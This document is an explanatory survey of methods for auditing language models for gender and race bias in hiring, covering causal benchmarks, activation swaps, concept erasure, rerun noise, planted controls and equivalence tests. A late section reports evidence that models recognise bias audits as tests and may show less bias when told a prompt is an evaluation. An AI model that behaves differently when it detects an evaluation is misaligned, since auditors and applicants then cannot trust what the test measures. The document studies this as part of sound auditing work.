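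Researchers can check a method for estimating concept effects against reference texts that show the correct effect. CEBaB, a benchmark from 2022, used short restaurant reviews that people had edited to change one of four concepts, such as whether the reviewer liked the ambiance. Toker and colleagues object that a person's edit is only a guess at what the text would have been if that concept had been different. In LIBERTy, they generate the reference texts from causal models instead.

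LIBERTy has three datasets, with 932 to 1,317 pairs of texts in each:

- posts on a medical forum, from which a model predicts the writer's disease;
- personal statements from job applicants, from which it predicts their quality;
- interviews with nurses, from which it predicts whether they will experience violence at work.

Toker and colleagues tried to explain five models. They trained three small ones, DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5, on the task and only prompted the other two, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o. They compared four families of explanation methods. Rewriting uses a language model to edit the text. Matching finds similar existing texts with a different value of the concept. Erasure removes information about the concept from the model's internal representation. Attribution divides credit for the model's performance among the concepts.

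The error in the table is the distance between the estimated and reference effects, so a perfect method scores 0. The ordering scores show how often a method correctly ranks changes or concepts by their effects, and a perfect method scores 1. The last column averages the published results for the three datasets.

| Method | Error | Ordering within a text | Ordering across a dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
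| Rewriting, by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Matching, using a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Matching on predicted concepts (two versions) | 0.44, 0.45 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.82, 0.77 |
| Matching on general similarity (two versions) | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.65, 0.64 | 0.73, 0.69 |
| Erasure (disease data, three trained models) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Attribution (three trained models) | – | – | 0.41 |

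Erasure was tested more narrowly than the other methods. On the data and models used to test erasure, rewriting performed about as poorly as erasure did, with an average error of 0.59 and an ordering score of 0.47. The best matching method had an error of 0.29 and an ordering score of 0.79.

Matching did well here for reasons that may not apply to real biographies. The synthetic texts usually state each concept outright, and each concept has only two to four values, so close matches are easy to find. They are rare among real biographies. The best method also had an advantage when the model under study was DeBERTa, because it finds matches using another DeBERTa model trained on the same task. Its average error was 0.16 for DeBERTa but 0.48 for GPT-4o.

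Rewriting scored higher than matching on the earlier CEBaB benchmark. Toker and colleagues suggest this is because CEBaB uses human edits as the reference, and a language model imitates human editors well. In LIBERTy, the reference is a total effect, so the model has to guess how a change in gender would alter a person's education and career. Rewriting's low score on LIBERTy is therefore weak evidence against using it to measure a direct effect.

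Rewriting had the lowest error of all the methods tested, at 0.43, on GPT-4o's assessment of job applicants, the case closest to a hiring audit. The best matching method had an error of 0.50 but was slightly better at ordering, with 0.65 against 0.60 for rewriting.

Toker and colleagues tried four editing prompts on the job applications, and the choice of prompt made some difference. Naming only the concept to change gave the worst results, with an error of 0.59. They recommend a prompt that lists the mediators and tells the editor to hold fixed anything that influences the concept, which had an error of 0.57. But a prompt that listed all the concepts did slightly better, with an error of 0.54.

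### How strongly the models respond to gender and race

Toker and colleagues also used their pairs of texts to measure how much each model responds to a concept. They added up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all possible answers. A score of 0.2 means changing the concept shifts 10 percentage points of probability from some answers to others. The last row shows how much the true answer changes in the causal model.

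| Model | Gender, job applicants | Race, job applicants | Gender, nurses | Race, nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.432 | 0.715 | 1.192 | 0.350 |
| T5 | 0.398 | 0.742 | 0.743 | 0.421 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.361 | 0.522 | 1.314 | 0.691 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.283 | 0.374 | 0.227 | 0.224 |
| GPT-4o | 0.208 | 0.417 | 0.594 | 0.724 |
| True effect | 0.369 | 0.636 | 1.271 | 0.484 |

They conclude that proprietary models respond much less to demographic concepts, probably because their developers trained them to. The evidence for this is thin. GPT-4o is the only proprietary model in the study, and Llama-3.1, whose weights are public, had lower scores in three of the four columns. GPT-4o also responded to the nurses' race more than any other model did, and more than the true effect would justify.

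GPT-4o's low score for the applicants' gender may have little to do with caution about gender. Its response was 56% of the true effect for gender, 50% for education and 38% for certificates, so it also responded weakly to ordinary qualifications. In these data gender affects quality only through education, so a model that responds weakly to education will tend to respond weakly to gender. The prompt also told GPT-4o to take demographic information into account, which a real employer's prompt would be unlikely to do.

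Some of the measured response may come from wording alone. In one published pair, a nurse called James becomes a woman and moves from psychiatry to intensive care, as the causal model requires. But the new text also drops the nurse's name and tells a different story about the nurse's training, which the causal model doesn't require. Because the score adds up absolute changes, the effects of these extra edits can't cancel out. Llama-3.1 scored between 0.208 and 0.227 for all seven concepts in the nurses' interviews, from gender to years of service, which may reflect a general sensitivity to rewording. An auditor could check this by having the editor reword each text without changing the gender and measuring how much the score changes.

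## Swapping gender information inside the model

An auditor who has a model's weights can change the model's activations instead of rewriting the biography. This avoids wording changes that an editor might accidentally introduce, such as adding "goal-oriented" to the men's versions. The auditor still has to find the part of the activations that encodes gender.

### Activations and the gender subspace

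At each layer, a language model holds a list of numbers for every token in the text, with 768 numbers per list in BERT and 4,096 in DeepSeek's 7B chat model. Each layer calculates new lists from the previous ones, passing information between tokens. In models that write from left to right, the answer comes from the last token's list, so an auditor can treat that list as the model's summary of a biography.

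A list of two numbers is a point on a plane, and a list of 768 numbers is a point in a 768-dimensional space. A concept such as gender may correspond to a direction in that space, meaning a fixed combination of the numbers. Several directions together form a subspace.

The simplest way to find a gender direction is to subtract the average activation for men's texts from the average for women's. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) does this with words for women and men. Another way is to train a linear probe to predict gender and use the direction in which its prediction changes fastest.

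*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a third method, distributed alignment search, which does not need a probe. It swaps the part of the activation that lies in a chosen subspace between two texts, and adjusts the subspace until the swap changes the output as expected. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies it to pronouns, where the expected output is clear. In a hiring audit, the auditor does not know what output to expect, because the effect of gender on the score is what the audit is meant to measure. Searching for the subspace that moves the score most would produce a large effect even if the subspace had nothing to do with gender. The auditor could instead find a subspace using a question about the applicant's pronouns, then use that subspace in the hiring prompt.

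### The swap in two dimensions

Write h_i for the activation of applicant i's biography and P h_i for the part of it that lies in the gender subspace. The internal counterpart of permutation importance replaces that part with applicant j's:

h_i − P h_i + P h_j.

The remaining layers then run as usual. The auditor compares the new score with the old one to measure prediction change, or with applicant i's true outcome to measure model reliance.

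Suppose each activation h has only two numbers and the gender direction is (0.6, 0.8). We find P h by multiplying each number in h by the matching number in the direction, adding the results, and multiplying the direction by that sum. Anna's activation is (5, −10), so the sum is 3 − 8 = −5 and P h is −5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−3, −4). Mark's activation is (7, 1), and his P h is (3, 4). The model's score is 60 + 2 × the activation's first number + its second.

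| | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's biography | (5, −10) | 60 |
| Anna's, with the gender part erased | (8, −6) | 70 |
| Anna's, with Mark's gender part | (11, −2) | 80 |

The swap raises Anna's score by 20 points. Swapping only the first number would have raised it by 4, because each number mixes gender with other information.

A different model might calculate its score as 60 + 0.8 × the first number − 0.6 × the second. It would give Anna 70 points both before and after the swap. A probe could read gender equally well from either model's activations, but only the first model uses gender to calculate the score.

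In a real model, the gender part varies from text to text instead of taking just two values, so two predictions per applicant are not enough and the auditor has to average over many random partners. Each extra partner takes less compute than a full run of the model, because only the layers after the swap have to run again.

The closest published version of this swap is in Guerner, Liu and colleagues' *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023). They keep the part of an activation outside the concept subspace, replace the part inside it with values from other texts that have the desired value of the concept, and average the model's predictions. They tested this on singular and plural verbs. After a swap along a single direction, GPT-2 and Llama 2 ranked the chosen verb form higher almost as often as they had originally ranked the correct form higher. The method failed for the grammatical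 gender of French adjectives, which they attribute to the small French model they had to use. Success with one concept therefore doesn't guarantee success with another, and an applicant's gender is probably harder to isolate than whether a verb is singular or plural.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) is, by its own account, the first study of the mechanisms behind language models' hiring behaviour. It found that alignment, the later training that shapes how a model responds to people, shifts the internal representation of disability towards lower odds of being hired and those of gender and race towards higher odds.

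Some researchers swap a whole layer instead of a subspace. Van Koevering and Field did this with 1,034 pairs of prompts that made the same request in phrasing associated with women or with men. The output changed most when they swapped early layers, where the phrasing was also easiest to detect with their probe. They take this as a sign that the model uses what the probe detected. But a whole layer carries every difference between two prompts, so what the probe detected may not be what changed the output.

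### Erasing instead of swapping

The swap grew out of earlier work that removed a concept from the activations without putting anything in its place. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing a property and measuring how much worse the model then does its task. They used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which for gender would work as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the activations.
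2. Remove the direction it uses from every activation.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until it does no better than always guessing the more common gender.

LEACE, a later method, calculates a single small change that provably removes all linear information about the concept. Mean projection is even simpler. It removes only the differences between group averages, which lie along one direction when there are two genders.

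In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) train a second copy of the language model to remove information about one concept, such as gender, while keeping information about concepts correlated with it. They then compare a classifier's predictions using the original model with its predictions using the copy. Because they remove the concept before training the classifier, the method is closer to dropping a column and refitting than to shuffling.

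Erasure and swapping can lead to different conclusions about the same model. In the two-number example, suppose the gender part is −5 for half the applicants and +5 for the other half, and is unrelated to the rest of the activation. Suppose also that the model gives gender twice the weight it has in the true outcome, which also contains noise with a variance of 25.

| | Expected squared error | Ratio to original |
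|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 50 | 1 |
| Gender part erased | 50 | 1 |
| Gender part swapped | 150 | 3 |

Erasing gender replaces a model that overweights it with one that underweights it by the same amount, so the loss does not change. An auditor who looked only at the loss after erasure would miss the original model's reliance on gender.

Experiments also support replacing information rather than only removing it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compared INLP with AlterRep on verb agreement in BERT. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the activation to the opposite side of their decision boundaries. Completeness measures how fully a method changes the target concept, and selectivity measures how well it preserves another one. In the final layer, AlterRep scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity,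 while INLP scored 0.33 and 0.78.

Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure does badly because no real sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so an erased activation doesn't correspond to any real text. This objection is weaker for gender, because a biography can leave gender unstated.

Guerner and colleagues compared swapping and erasing with human edits to the CEBaB restaurant reviews. When a BERT classifier predicted star ratings, swapping along LEACE's direction instead of erasing it reduced the error in the direction of the estimated effects from 0.77 to 0.58, where 0 is perfect. With GPT-2, the error fell only from 1.00 to 0.99. Swapping is the better default, but on this evidence neither method is accurate enough to replace text edits.

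### Information the model does not use

Elazar and colleagues found another case of a model encoding information without using it. A probe trained on BERT's activations predicted with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for guessing. Yet removing this information slightly improved BERT's word prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt BERT's predictions. Measuring the output after the change, as in the swap, avoids relying on probe accuracy.

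A swap may also change nothing because it came too late. If a model lowers a woman's score in layer 10, swapping gender in layer 20 leaves the lower score in place. Elazar and colleagues suggest something similar for phrase boundaries, which BERT may use in earlier layers. An auditor should therefore repeat the swap at several layers before reporting that a model doesn't rely on gender.

An effect can also be spurious, because any damage to the activations may change the output. The standard check is to remove the same number of random directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the BERT study with this control. The table gives word-prediction accuracy after each removal, with the result for random directions in brackets. Accuracy before any removal was 94.1%.

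| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

In two of the three INLP tests, random removal did more damage than targeted removal, so those tests provide no evidence that BERT uses the property. INLP had applied 779 and 765 projections to activations with only 768 dimensions, which left little information of any kind. The other methods removed at most 45 directions and passed the comparison with random removal every time.

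A single random direction can be too weak a control for gender, because one direction out of 768 carries very little information of any kind and swapping along it will barely change the score. A fairer comparison uses many random directions and scales each change to the same length as the gender change. The auditor can also swap along the direction for an unrelated concept with two values, such as whether the biography mentions a hobby.

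### Gender outside the subspace

A linear method can miss information that depends on combinations of numbers. Suppose women's activations are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and men's are (1, −1) or (−1, 1), all equally common. Both groups average (0, 0), so there is no difference in means to remove, and no straight line separates the groups. But gender can still be recovered by multiplying the two numbers, since the product is always 1 for women and −1 for men.

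Real activations can retain traces of gender after erasure. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, erased gender from BERT's activations for the *Bias in Bios* biographies and then tried to recover it with nonlinear classifiers. When they used the best erasure method that preceded Obliviator, the classifiers still beat chance by 8 points with ordinary BERT and by 14 points with a version trained further on occupations.

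Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, brought the classifiers down to chance, but as it removed gender, the activations also became less useful for predicting occupation. This loss was smaller when the method could use occupation labels to decide what to keep, and with those labels it was only mild for DeepSeek's activations. They infer that the loss reflects associations a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a link in the real world. In a separate test on race and sentiment, the loss grew as the sample became more skewed.

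Obliviator is of limited use for auditing an existing model. It re-encodes the activations in a form that the model's remaining layers were not trained to process, so the auditor would have to train a new predictor on the re-encoded activations.

Later layers can also restore what an auditor removes. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about broad parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, removing a gender direction at one layer reduced the share of "female" answers for nurses only to 30%. The paper attributes the remaining "female" answers to gender information in other directions, tokens and layers.

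Canby and colleagues use validation probes, which are separate classifiers trained on separate data, to check whether a swap missed any gender information. After a swap from woman to man, a validation probe for gender should predict "man" with near certainty. At least one probe should be nonlinear, and the auditor should run it on later layers too. If a probe still predicts "woman", a small change in the score doesn't show that the model relies little on gender.

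The best method also depended on the layer. In the first nine of BERT's twelve layers, the most reliable methods were nonlinear ones that nudge the activation until a small neural network changes its prediction. AlterRep was best in the last three. A linear subspace may therefore work least well for an auditor who wants to intervene early, before the model has used gender.

### Other information inside the subspace

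The opposite error is to swap more than gender. In the simulated data of Lipton and colleagues, female applicants had 5 years of experience on average and male applicants had 11. Suppose an activation's first number is −1 for women and 1 for men, and its second is years of experience. The difference between the group averages is (2, 6), which is mostly experience. Swapping along this direction turns an average woman, (−1, 5), into an average man, (1, 11). A model that scored applicants only on experience would raise her score from 5 to 11 and appear to rely on gender.

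Guerner and colleagues show that erasing all statistical trace of a concept can make this worse. In their example, a model uses "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, so the choice of verb reveals grammatical number. Removing everything that predicts number would also remove the verb's identity.

An auditor can reduce the problem by finding the direction from texts in which gender is unrelated to the other content, such as pairs of biographies that differ only in gender. Experience then cancels out of the average difference between the genders. However, an editor has to write those pairs, and the direction will also capture any other change the editor consistently makes when swapping gender.

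Validation probes can also check whether the swap changed information other than gender. A probe for experience or occupation should make the same prediction before and after the swap. Canby and colleagues trained their validation probes on samples in which the two concepts were independent, because otherwise a probe for one may partly detect the other.

Elazar and colleagues use a different check. They give the erased property back as an explicit label and retrain the layers that follow. If performance recovers, the loss of that property can explain the damage. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated this check after removing grammatical relations, accuracy recovered to about 97% if they had used mean projection or LEACE for the removal, but only to 87% with INLP, which had evidently removed other information too.

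Collateral change is harder to control when the auditor has no gender labels. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, using answers from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. They found the 50 directions in which the activations for users' answers varied most closely with those for their "About Me" profiles. They then removed these directions and trained a new classifier to predict whether an answer was helpful.

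The method worked well for country but did little for gender. On Stack Overflow, it cut the gap in true positive rates between countries from 11.5 points to 2.0, while removing random directions cut it only to 10.8. The gender gap on Super User fell from 11.6 points to 10.4, hardly better than the 10.7 from removing random directions, and on Stack Overflow it rose from 0.3 to 1.5.

These are fairness gaps in a newly trained classifier, so they don't measure how much an existing model relies on gender. A profile also conveys expertise, location and status, and the method removes these along with gender. That may suit a developer who wants to reduce several biases at once, but an auditor could not attribute the effect to gender.

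### Activations the model never produces

A swapped activation combines parts of two real ones, so it may lie outside the range the model normally produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this with an example in which a model's activations fill a circle of radius 5 around (0, 0). The points (5, 0) and (0, 5) are both on the edge, but combining the first coordinate of (5, 0) with the second of (0, 5) gives (5, 5), which is outside the circle, 7.07 from the centre. The paper also shows that some swaps will leave the range unless the activations fill a box whose sides line up with the swapped directions. It reports that three commonly used methods produced activations outside the model's usual distribution.

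Activations that differ from those of real inputs are harmless if the later layers ignore the difference, but they can also produce an effect that would never occur in practice. In a small network that Grant and colleagues constructed, three units contribute to a score, and a positive score means class A. The third unit is inactive for every real input. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B activation changed the decision to A, but in one case the entire score came from the third unit. The result looked like a successful test of how the network recognises class A, although the network never recognises real inputs that way.

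They recommend reporting how far the altered activations lie from real ones and repeating the test in varied contexts, because a change that looks harmless with one prompt may alter the output with another. An auditor can also move each altered activation back into the range of real ones and check whether the effect remains; in the constructed network, it disappeared.

Another option is to penalise unrealistic activations while searching for the subspace. On artificial data, the penalty reduced the distance between altered and real activations from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance lowers the risk but does not eliminate it.

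### The correlation problem moves into the activations

The internal swap avoids broken sentences and unwanted rewording, but correlated inputs still cause problems, now in the activations instead of the words. If most of the women in the data are nurses, their activations combine "woman" with "nurse", and swapping the gender part creates combinations the model has rarely or never produced. Guerner and colleagues define their measure as if the gender part and the rest of the activation were independent, and acknowledge that this "likely never holds for a concept in practice".

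The auditor therefore faces the same choice as with tabular data. Swapping freely risks extrapolation, while keeping only realistic activations has the same weakness as conditional model reliance: it understates reliance when the rest of the activation already reveals gender. If the model stores gender in two places, swapping only one can leave the score unchanged, as with a duplicate column.

The auditor still has to decide what counts as gender. In a text edit, anyone can check whether Wellesley became Amherst. In an internal swap, the decision depends on the texts used to find the subspace. A subspace found from biographies that differ only in names and pronouns may leave the effect of a women's college in place, while one found from biographies of real men and women will include the college along with their different careers. An auditor who reports an internal swap should publish those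 texts, because nobody can tell what changed from a list of 4,096 numbers.

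## Checking that the audit measures the model and not its own design

Two name-swap audits from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, the study of Japanese résumés, five models scored candidates from 1 to 10. Over 2,976 pairs, the same résumé scored 0.162 points higher on average with a woman's name than with a man's. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five other models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

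### Comparing the two designs

| | Japanese study | Vohra and Ravikiran |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does gender affect the score? | Do rating and ranking give opposite results on race? |
| Materials | 60 résumés in Japanese | 12 profiles in each of three domains |
| Names | 12 pairs of first names, one surname | 40 full names |
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B |
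| Answer | Score from 1 to 10, then reasons | Rating from 1 to 5, yes or no, or a ranking of four |

A difference can be nonzero and still not be significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring ratings, Black names scored 0.047 points higher than White names (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092). That would count as significant if it were the study's only comparison, but not as one of 36.

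The standardised effects are also hard to compare because the two studies divide by different standard deviations. The Japanese study's effect is 0.22 standard deviations of the differences within pairs, while Vohra and Ravikiran's effect for Black names is 0.04 standard deviations of the scores across applications. As a share of the rating scale, the two effects are 1.8% and 1.2%.

Even so, the difference between the studies is probably real. Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring ratings were precise enough to reliably detect a difference between Black and White names of about 1.6% of the scale, so a gender effect as large as the Japanese one would probably have shown up. The most obvious explanation is that the studies used different models. Within the Japanese study alone, the standardised effect ranged from 0.07 for Llama, which was not significant, to 0.38 for GPT-4o. Language and résumé format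 could also matter, and separating these explanations would require testing the same models on both sets of materials.

### Rerunning the same prompt

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so some decisions will change after a name swap even if the name has no effect. To measure this noise, the auditor reruns unchanged prompts. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) did this with a model that made six yes-or-no decisions about each of 16 invented patients. On average, two runs disagreed on 8.7% of decisions. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

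Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero does not always make a model's decisions repeatable. At that setting, three of four models running on the researchers' own computer gave the same decisions every time, but a model on a commercial service still gave inconsistent decisions in 22 of 960 comparisons.

The Japanese study ran each prompt once at temperature zero, but its test without names acted as an accidental rerun, because removing the names made the man's and woman's prompts identical. Even so, 17% of these pairs received different scores. The standard deviation of the differences was 0.57 points, compared with about 0.74 for pairs with names, so noise may account for around 60% of the variance in the differences between paired scores. Noise does not explain the average advantage for women, which almost disappeared without the names. GPT-4o is missing from the test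 without names because it refused many of those prompts.

Auditors often report a flip rate, the share of decisions that change when the attribute changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues show how it relates to noise. If the model says yes to the man's version with probability p_m and to the woman's with probability p_w, then

expected flip rate = average rerun flip rate of the two versions + (p_w − p_m)².

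Suppose a model approves the man's version 50% of the time and the woman's 60% of the time. Two runs of the man's version disagree 50% of the time, and two runs of the woman's 48%. The man's and woman's versions disagree with each other 50% of the time, so the flip rate is the same as for rerunning the man's version, even though gender changes the chance of approval by 10 percentage points. A flip rate no higher than the noise from rerunning is therefore not evidence of equal treatment. The auditor also needs to check whether the changes favour one group.

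Noise can change a shortlist substantially. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) scored 572 CVs seven times with each model and compared each run's top five for a job with the top five by average score. On average, a single run left out 30% of the top five by average score for GPT-6 Luna and 18% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Adding a line stating the candidate's gender removed 37% of GPT-6 Luna's shortlisted candidates from the shortlist, whether the line said male or female, and 8% to 10% of GPT-6.1 Sol's.

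These figures are not quite comparable. The reruns rescored every CV, while the gender test rescored one CV and left its competitors' scores fixed, so the shortlist had fewer chances to change in the gender test. A fair noise baseline would also rescore one CV at a time.

Noise can also hide a real effect. JEV, a model that returns scores without generating text, gave CVs labelled female an advantage of 0.12 points out of 100. Its scores hardly varied between runs, and the advantage was statistically significant. The estimated advantage from GPT-6 Luna was larger, at 0.33 points, but was not significant.

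Even a model with stable scores needs a control edit. Another model, Laya, gave identical scores in every run, but adding either gender line removed 16% to 18% of its shortlisted candidates. Its scores probably change when any line is added, which an auditor could check by adding one unrelated to gender.

### Order, format and wording

Wu and Xiao presented each pair of patients in both orders because models often favour one position. Without that precaution, position bias can look like gender bias. Suppose a model ignores gender but picks the first of two candidates 60% of the time. If the auditor lists the woman first in 80% of the prompts, the model will choose women 56% of the time.

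Vohra and Ravikiran rotated the order of candidates in rankings of four and found that the first candidate gained 0.11 places (95% interval 0.03 to 0.18). This was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference. The interval for the difference between the two includes zero, so order may not have mattered more than demographics. But in an unbalanced audit, order could clearly produce an effect of similar size.

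The question format can also change the direction of the measured bias. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models requests for financial help under different names. When the models rated one request at a time from 1 to 5, requests with Asian names scored 0.05 points higher than those with White names. When the models ranked requests side by side, those with Asian names came 0.067 places lower. An auditor who used only one format would have missed the bias in the other direction.

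Vohra and Ravikiran looked for this reversal in hiring, lending and triage and did not find it. But their main estimate, for Black names in hiring, was too imprecise to rule out a reversal as large as the one Lukk found. Their rankings also allowed ties, and they suggest that part of the original reversal may come from forcing models to put equal candidates in order. Rewording the hiring instructions in two ways made almost no difference. An auditor can try one or two formats besides the company's own to see how much the result depends on the format.

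### The same applications for every group

In a name-swap audit, every group should receive the same applications. This is easy to get wrong. In Vohra and Ravikiran's test of wording, one reworded instruction seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points relative to White applicants. But the applications with Black names were weaker, averaging 2.96 under the original instruction, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. When the researchers compared the groups on the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

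The cause was the schedule for assigning names. If an auditor assigns four names in rotation to twelve applications, each name goes to the same three applications on every pass, because twelve is a multiple of four. The names still look evenly spread. The auditor can avoid the problem by giving every application every name, or by checking that the groups' applications have equal average scores under a common name.

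Each group also needs several names. Young and Matthews, who used two names for White men, found that Google's gemma3 rated pain slightly higher for every other group than for White men. The average difference was 0.133 points when the White man was called Greg Baker and 0.010 when he was called Todd Walsh, so nearly all of the difference came from one name.

### Planted controls

A planted control is an effect of known size that the auditor inserts to see whether the audit recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted four in their triage rankings.

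| Planted difference (places) | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the sizes of the planted differences, but the intervals for the two smallest include zero. The audit could therefore detect a difference of 0.25 places but not one of 0.067 places, the size of Lukk's result for Asian names.

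Planting a difference in the rankings tests the statistical analysis but doesn't show whether the model noticed the names. An auditor could test the whole procedure by telling the model to give women one extra point and checking that the audit detects the difference. This assumes that the model follows the instruction, so the auditor should first try it on a few applications that state the applicant's gender.

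Some prompts prevent the model's answer from changing. In a pilot by Young and Matthews, the text included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied that number every time. Those models' ratings could not have differed by race or sex, even if the models were biased. The researchers removed the patients' ratings before the main study.

### Reporting that there is no effect

A nonsignificant result may only mean that the sample was too small. To support a claim of no meaningful effect, the auditor uses an equivalence test. The auditor sets the margin in advance at the smallest effect that would matter, then checks whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within it.

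Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from two differences that Lukk had published, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 places in a ranking. Their first estimate for Black names in the hiring rankings was 0.03 places, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.20, which was far too wide to fit within the 0.067 margin. They then collected 600 more sets of four applications from the five models. The new estimate was 0.008, with a bound of 0.052, inside the margin. They disclose that they decided to collect more data after seeing the first result.

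The hiring ratings also passed, with a bound of 0.084 points, within the margin of 0.090. The difference was significantly above zero before correction, which is compatible with passing because an effect can be real and still smaller than the margin. The ranking tests could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.132 places in lending and 0.232 in triage, so they can't exclude an effect as large as the margin.

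The margin determines which differences count as "no effect." In a hiring audit, the smallest change in score that would alter who gets an interview is a better starting point than a previously published difference, which is convenient but gives little information about harm.

### When models recognise the test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had answered earlier and asked what the request was for. When the request contained one application under four names from different racial groups, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The question was open-ended, but the models gave this description only when asked, so the figure doesn't show that they had detected a test when they ranked the candidates.

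The models gave the same description, also 89% of the time, when the four applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The description may therefore have been prompted by the near-identical applications rather than by race. The rate fell to 2% when applications of varying quality disguised the comparison, and it was 0% for single applications. Rates were much higher with multiple-choice questions, but the models then also labelled 74% of disguised sets with no demographic comparison as fairness tests.

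A model that recognizes an audit is not necessarily hiding a bias. The models ranked the four applications equally every time, whether only the name or only the hobby differed. Equal ranks are a reasonable answer to applications that are otherwise identical, but they don't show how the model would treat applicants who differ in other ways.

Lukk's results give more reason for concern. When models divided $10,000 among otherwise identical requests with names from different racial groups, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the requests also differed in their circumstances, it did so only 2% of the time, and the average gap between White and other names rose from $36 to $121. Lukk suggests that the models may have recognised a test, or that the prompts may have resembled bias tests in their training data. The models may also have judged equal shares to be fair when only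 the names differed.

There is some direct evidence that awareness of a test can reduce bias. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a donation task, unrelated to demographic groups, in which adding a sentence saying the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the measured bias in almost all the models. The effect may be smaller when models have to recognize the test themselves.

A company's real applicants will rarely include four copies of the same person. If a model treats obvious copies equally, that is weak evidence about how it behaves in normal use, and the fact that it recognises the test is not evidence that it discriminates in normal use. Disguised sets and single applications are closer to what it would normally see. Most name-swap audits of hiring, including the Japanese study, already show one application at a time.

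### How many pairs an audit needs

The number of pairs depends on the standardised paired effect d, the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the auditor needs about

n = (2.80/d)²

independent pairs. Young and Matthews use the same formula, rearranged, to report the smallest difference their study could detect. An effect of 0.22, as in the Japanese study, needs about 162 pairs. An effect of 0.05 needs about 3,100.

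Pairs that share a résumé or a name are not independent. If something in a résumé's text leads a model to favour women, the model will tend to favour them under every pair of names. With m pairs per résumé and a correlation of ρ between their differences, the required number of pairs grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The Japanese study had about 50 pairs for each of its 60 résumés. A correlation of 0.05 would multiply the requirement by 3.45, to about 560 pairs for an effect of 0.22 and 10,800 for an effect of 0.05. Sharing names across pairs raises the requirement further in the same way.

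Extra calls are usually better used on new résumés than on reruns. If noise makes up 60% of the variance, as it may in the Japanese study, averaging five runs of each prompt raises d from 0.22 to about 0.30. The audit then needs about 85 pairs instead of 162, but running 85 pairs five times takes as many calls as running 425 pairs once. Reruns are still needed to measure the noise and to find out how gender affects a particular applicant.

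### The paired permutation test

Permutation importance shuffles an input, runs the model again and measures how much the result changes. A permutation test shuffles the gender labels on existing scores, so it doesn't require running the model again. It gives the probability of an average difference at least as large as the observed one if gender had no effect.

In the paired version, the auditor subtracts the man's score from the woman's for each résumé. If gender has no effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so the auditor flips the signs in every possible combination and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

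Suppose six résumés give differences of 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and −1, which add up to 8. Of the 2⁶ = 64 combinations of signs, four give a total of 8 or more and four give −8 or less. The p-value is 8/64 = 0.125, so the result is not significant even though women scored higher on five of the six résumés.

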